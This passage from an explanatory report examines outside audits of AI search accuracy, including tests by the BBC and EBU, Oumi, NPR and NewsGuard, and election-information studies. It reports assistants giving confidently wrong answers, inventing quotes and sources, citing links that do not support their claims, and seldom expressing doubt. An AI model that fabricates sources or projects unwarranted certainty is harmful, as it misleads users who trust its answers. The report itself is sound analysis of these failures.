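- how many prompts the developer used, where they came from, and whether it selected any because an earlier model had failed on them
- the error rates of both models, and whether they count claims or responses
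- what counts as an error, and what makes one major
- which grader the developer used, and how often it misses errors and raises false alarms
- the margin of error for the difference between the models
- how often each model abstained, and how many correct claims it made per answer
- which prompts and answers outsiders can examine, or who has audited the private ones

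## Outside tests of AI search products

Journalists, broadcasters, fact-checkers and nonprofits test AI search by putting questions to the products the public uses. These audits cover the whole product, including its default model, its search tool and when it searches. But auditors can't hold any of these parts constant, and companies change them often. In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Ortiz quotes Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University, who considers such audits the only option for outsiders because researchers rarely get more controlled access to these products.

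The failure rates in these audits range from about 6% to 90%, largely because the auditors asked different questions and counted different things as failures.

### Identifying news articles

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, describes a test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The tools included ChatGPT Search, Copilot, Gemini and two versions each of Perplexity and Grok. The researchers picked ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from every article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. More than 60% of the 1,600 replies were wrong.

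Some publishers blocked AI companies' crawlers, so a tool may have had no permitted way to reach an article. It could still have replied that it could not find the source, but most tools were bad at declining to answer. The paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than the free ones.

The 60% figure applies only to tracing a passage to its source, a small part of what people use AI search for. The researchers also chose only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among the first three results. This selection guaranteed that Google would succeed, so the study does not show how much better an ordinary search engine is at this task.

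More than a year after the study, The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (May 2026) repeated its findings that ChatGPT Search was completely right on 28% of the queries and completely wrong on 57%, and that Perplexity had the lowest failure rate, 37%. The article adds that these numbers "have not improved", citing a newer study. But that study used different questions, so it cannot show whether the tools had become better at tracing excerpts. Testing that would require repeating the original queries on the current products.

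### Journalists' ratings of news answers

The largest audit that relied on human judges was *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from real searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the organisers did not choose them to be difficult. Each prompt also included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Broadcasters that normally blocked AI crawlers removed the blocks during the test.

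In all, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of opinion from fact, without knowing which assistant had written them. An issue was "significant" if it had a material effect, which for accuracy meant that it could mislead a reader.

They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and an issue of some kind in 81%. Both figures include problems other than false statements. Sourcing problems, such as missing links and links that do not support the text, were the most common significant issue, at 31%. Significant accuracy problems appeared in 20% of the answers.

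| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini raised the overall figure considerably. About 34% of answers from the other three assistants had a significant issue. All four assistants had such issues with accuracy at similar rates, from 18% to 22%. ChatGPT was then running on GPT-4o, and in OpenAI's own test 20.6% of that model's responses had a major factual error. The two tests used different questions and graders, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the journalists' standard for accuracy was not unusually strict.

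Many of the errors were out-of-date facts. When asked in late May 2025 who the pope was, Copilot named Francis and added that he had died on 21 April. Answers about changing stories had the most problems. Not counting sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Of the 1,053 answers with a direct quote, 12% had a significant problem with the quote's accuracy, and some quotes appeared to be invented.

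The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and its own results improved between the two rounds. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. That 14-point drop is larger than its margin of error of about eight points. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which is within the margin. The questions may also have been easier the second time, because the organisers had to choose them further in advance and so included fewer developing stories. On the other hand, the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants, and the second used free ones.

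The participating broadcasters have an interest in the outcome, because AI search competes with them for readers and the report calls for regulation. Hiding the assistants' names keeps evaluators from favouring one company over another, but they could still judge all of the assistants too strictly.

The figures soon became outdated because the products changed. When the report came out in October 2025, the free version of ChatGPT had already moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The EBU was still using the figures in July 2026, when it called for stronger accountability at a United Nations event in Geneva, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

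### Google's AI Overviews before and after an upgrade

The EBU left out Google's AI Overviews because they often did not appear for news questions. *The New York Times* asked the AI company Oumi to test them. The *Miami Herald* reprinted the *Times* article on the results as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Oumi ran the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA through Google in October 2025, when Google used a Gemini 2 model for the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3.

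| Result | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews with the correct answer | 85% | 91% |
| Correct overviews that their sources did not fully support | 37% | 56% |
| Overviews both correct and fully supported (calculated) | about 54% | about 40% |

The upgrade made the answers more accurate and harder to verify. For example, an overview stated that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the correct year is 1986. Of the three pages it linked to, one did not mention the date, one was inexact, and the third, from Wikipedia, gave both years. In another case, Google linked to a list of Classical Music Hall of Fame members that includes Yo-Yo Ma, but the overview stated that there was no record of his induction.

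According to Oumi, its software searched Google, took a screenshot of each overview and collected the passages that the overview linked to. GPT-5 compared the answer with SimpleQA's answer key, and Oumi's model, HallOumi++, checked every claim against the linked passages. "Correct" refers only to the answer to the question, so an overview could add a false detail and still pass. "Fully supported" is much stricter, because a single unsupported claim fails the whole overview. Of the individual claims, 67% were supported.

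That leaves a third of the claims unsupported, three times the 11.0% that Xu and colleagues found in their larger study of AI Overviews. The choice of evidence probably explains part of the gap. Oumi used only the passages that Google's links highlight, while Xu and colleagues used the cited pages. If a page gives a museum's opening date in its second paragraph but the link highlights the fifth, Oumi counts the date as unsupported. Oumi acknowledges that Google's system may use text outside the highlighted passages. Another possible reason for the gap is that SimpleQA's questions are more obscure than most searches.

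Google replied that the study had "serious holes". It objected that Oumi had used one AI to grade another, and that SimpleQA is full of errors and does not reflect what people search for.

Errors in the answer key affect the accuracy figures but not the finding about sources, which did not use the key. If 3% of the key is wrong, as SimpleQA's developers estimated, Google's true error rates on the two dates were about 12% and 6% instead of 15% and 9%. The improvement was then larger than it appeared, a fall of 50% instead of 40%.

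The objection to the AI grader is stronger. People checked a small sample of the verdicts, including 25 accurate overviews, in which HallOumi raised no false alarms and missed about 3% of the problems. That sample is too small to establish an error rate for thousands of overviews. Oumi also names GPT-5 as the accuracy grader in one part of its account and GPT-4 in another. The company sells tools for building models like HallOumi, so it benefits from the attention. Still, it used the same method on both dates, and the grader's mistakes would need to have changed a great deal to produce the rise from 37% to 56%. That could happen if the newer overviews were longer, since an overview with more claims has more chances to fail.

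The most widely spread claim is that AI Overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, and Google's point about typical searches matters most here. The calculation applies the 9% error rate to more than five trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour. It assumes that every search produces an overview, which Ortiz points out is false, and that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions. Google has the data to make a better estimate but has not published one. Sap considers Google's complaint about the questions "somewhat valid", but argues that outside tests are crucial because companies have a conflict of interest.

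### False stories from state media

Testers can also ask about claims they know to be false. In July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, did this with 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports the results. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines, three of which also produced AI summaries.

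An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the story at the beginning, analysed it correctly somewhere in the text and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots met these criteria about three-quarters of the time. The rest ranged from muddled answers to complete failures. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and did not question it until the sixth paragraph.

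This audit is unusual in using ordinary search results as a baseline. NPR compared how often each kind of tool failed to challenge a false story at all. A search engine failed if the only relevant results on its first page repeated the story. Chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, while AI summaries failed more often. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, but Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of them. The baseline is generous to search engines, since a page of results passes if it contains one sound link, whether or not anyone would click on it.

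With 30 questions, a score of 75% for a single chatbot has a margin of error of about 15 points. Bing produced a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on 14 summaries at most. Each story also appears in two questions, which makes the effective sample smaller. The contrast between chatbots and summaries is still worth taking seriously, but small differences between products could be due to chance.

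Google disagreed with the method, arguing that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and that such questions are rare. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Microsoft said that its answers are based on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. The questions that NPR reported to Microsoft no longer produce an AI summary, and Google has updated some of its answers. A later test with the same questions would therefore show improvement even if the products handled other false stories no better.

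The sources a chatbot finds affect how accurate its answers are. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones. One of the false stories claimed that millions of people in Taiwan had signed a petition against the president. In NPR's test, ChatGPT pointed out that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. In NewsGuard's own test, Copilot supported the story with an article from AmigoNews. That site belongs to a network of 13 fake news sites that a French government agency traced to employees of Chinese state media.

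NewsGuard also regularly tests ten AI tools on false claims in the news, using both neutral and leading prompts, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). The share of prompts that produced a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, while the share that the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Among the prompts they answered, false claims rose from about 26% to 35%, roughly half the increase across all prompts.

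In August 2026 the British charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake images and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation both before and after the charity published its fact checks. A correct article on the web evidently helps only if the system finds it and relies on it over pages that repeat the claim.

### Voting rules and candidates

Election questions are hard for AI search because the answers depend on where the voter lives. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that registration deadlines, postal voting procedures and polling places in the United States differ by state, county or precinct and change with every election. A page for the wrong year or a neighbouring state can look exactly like the right one.

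Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven AI products for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The products were ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports that the whole project covered 151,872 answers about 63 contested races and found substantial gaps between English and Spanish.

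In October, 13.9% of seven AI products' answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises a report by NPR. Errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline, appeared in 5.9% of the answers. Claude was wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven products answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged only about 7%. The overall rate therefore doesn't describe any of the products well, and a voter's risk depended mainly on which one they used.

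In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. McQue (2026) reports the companies' replies in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface instead of the public website. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

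Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because a developer interface can lack the consumer product's instructions and tools. But if Claude's error rate is similar on the website, the interface cannot be the main reason for its result. Publishing the two sets of answers side by side would show whether it is.

*The Washington Post* gave six chatbots a harder task, writing voter guides for addresses in every US county. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports frequent errors in more than 3,000 guides. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and 48% of the time the chatbots failed to say which congressional district an address was in. Many errors came from websites that also seemed to have been written with AI.

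Anchor Change's *voters are using ai to fact check* reports on a smaller British test, in which the think tank Demos asked AI services about three real constituencies in the Scottish election. Demos found misinformation in response to 34% of its questions, a higher rate than in the American test on voting rules. Some answers gave the wrong election date or falsely claimed that voters needed to show identification.

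### Why the rates differ

The definition of a failure can affect a test's failure rate more than the choice of product does. In a study by the company Forum AI, four chatbots answered more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error, but 90% of those same answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

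| Test | When the products were tested or the results published | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| News excerpts, eight tools | Published March 2025 | The tool identifies the article wrongly | Over 60% |
| News questions, four assistants | Tested May–June 2025 | Any significant issue | 45% |
| Same answers | Same | A significant issue with accuracy | 20% |
| SimpleQA, AI Overviews | Tested February 2026 | The answer does not match the key | 9% |
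| Election questions, four chatbots | Published May 2026 | At least one factual error | 36% |
| Same answers | Same | A failure on accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |
| State propaganda, six chatbots | Tested July 2026 | The answer does not clearly debunk the story | About 25% |
| Voting rules, seven products | Tested October 2026 | The answer is wrong or outdated | 13.9% |
| Same answers | Same | The error could mislead a voter | 5.9% |

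Repeated tests are better evidence of change than the rates in the table, which fall over time in places but do not show progress. The results of repeated tests are mixed. Oumi found fewer wrong answers and the BBC found fewer significant issues when they repeated their tests, but the rate of false claims in NewsGuard's regular test nearly doubled in a year.

The tests differ in their questions as well as their definitions. Half of NPR's questions contained a false premise, and SimpleQA's are difficult by design. The EBU used ordinary questions, but its prompts asked for a particular broadcaster's reporting, which gives an assistant more opportunities to cite the wrong page. None of these sets is a random sample of what people ask, so the rates can't be read as the chance that a user's next answer will be wrong.

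A large sample doesn't guarantee a useful rate either. The voting test covered far more answers than NPR's, so its sampling error is small, but its results still depend on the interface and on how the testers weighted the products. A small test with careful coding can be more informative about one kind of failure. An AI Overview may also change within seconds when someone repeats the same search, and a test that runs each question only once misses this variation.

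### The missing baseline

Whether people would be better off without AI search also depends on how often the alternatives fail. Someone who looks up a voting deadline with an ordinary search engine can open last year's page, and newspapers print errors and corrections. Of the audits above, only NPR's also tested search engines on the same questions. The EBU and BBC acknowledge that all media organisations make some errors of the kind they counted, but their journalists did not rate any human-written answers.

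The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured what people learned from AI chatbots. It reports that around one in eight voters used them for information at the time of a British election. In its experiment, people who looked up political issues with a chatbot gained about as much knowledge as those who used a search engine. This is evidence against the view that errors in AI answers leave users worse informed overall. However, users could gain knowledge on average even if chatbots occasionally made serious errors, such as giving a wrong registration date.

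A stronger audit would give the same questions to people with an ordinary search engine and to people with an AI search product, and mark both groups' conclusions. The CIVI test of questions about government rules did part of this. Its volunteers, using a search engine, did better than the best model, but they had no time limit and the questions were multiple choice. This result is compatible with the finding that people looking up a political issue learn about as much with either tool, since patient searchers may still do better than AI on hard questions about rules.

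### What users trust and prefer

Citations protect users only if people open them. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. In separate BBC research, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

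In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), Li and Aral ran a randomised experiment with a large sample representative of the US population. On average, participants trusted AI search results less than traditional ones. Adding links and citations raised their trust in the AI results, even when the links were wrong or invented. Showing the system's confidence in its answer lowered trust, whether that confidence was high or low. Companies therefore have an incentive to display citations whatever their quality, and to hide uncertainty because showing it may put users off.

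The wording of an answer also affects whether people rely on it. Ortiz describes an experiment by Sap and colleagues in which people saw a trivia question and only the opening words of a reply. Nearly 90% relied on the reply when the opening expressed certainty, and about 90% chose to look up the answer themselves when it expressed doubt. However, the EBU's reviewers found that assistants seldom gave such warnings and tended to sound confident even when they were wrong.

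The same habits affect rankings based on users' votes. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 24,000 conversations in which people asked two AI search systems their own questions at once, along with about 12,000 votes for the better answer. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the text. They also generally preferred answers that cited community platforms.

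Suppose 100 people compare a false answer with ten links and a true answer with two. If 25 open the links and choose the true answer, but 55 of the other 75 choose the answer with more links, the false answer wins 55 to 45. People usually ask a question because they don't know the answer, so most voters can't spot the error without checking.

Votes also only compare answers, so one can win because the alternative was worse, and a system could rise in the ranking while its share of false answers stayed the same. Voters may reasonably care about clarity, detail and layout as well as accuracy, and researchers cannot tell from a vote which of these decided it. Such rankings are good evidence of what people like to use. To find out whether they also reflect factuality, researchers could fact-check both answers in a random sample of the conversations and count how often the more accurate one won.
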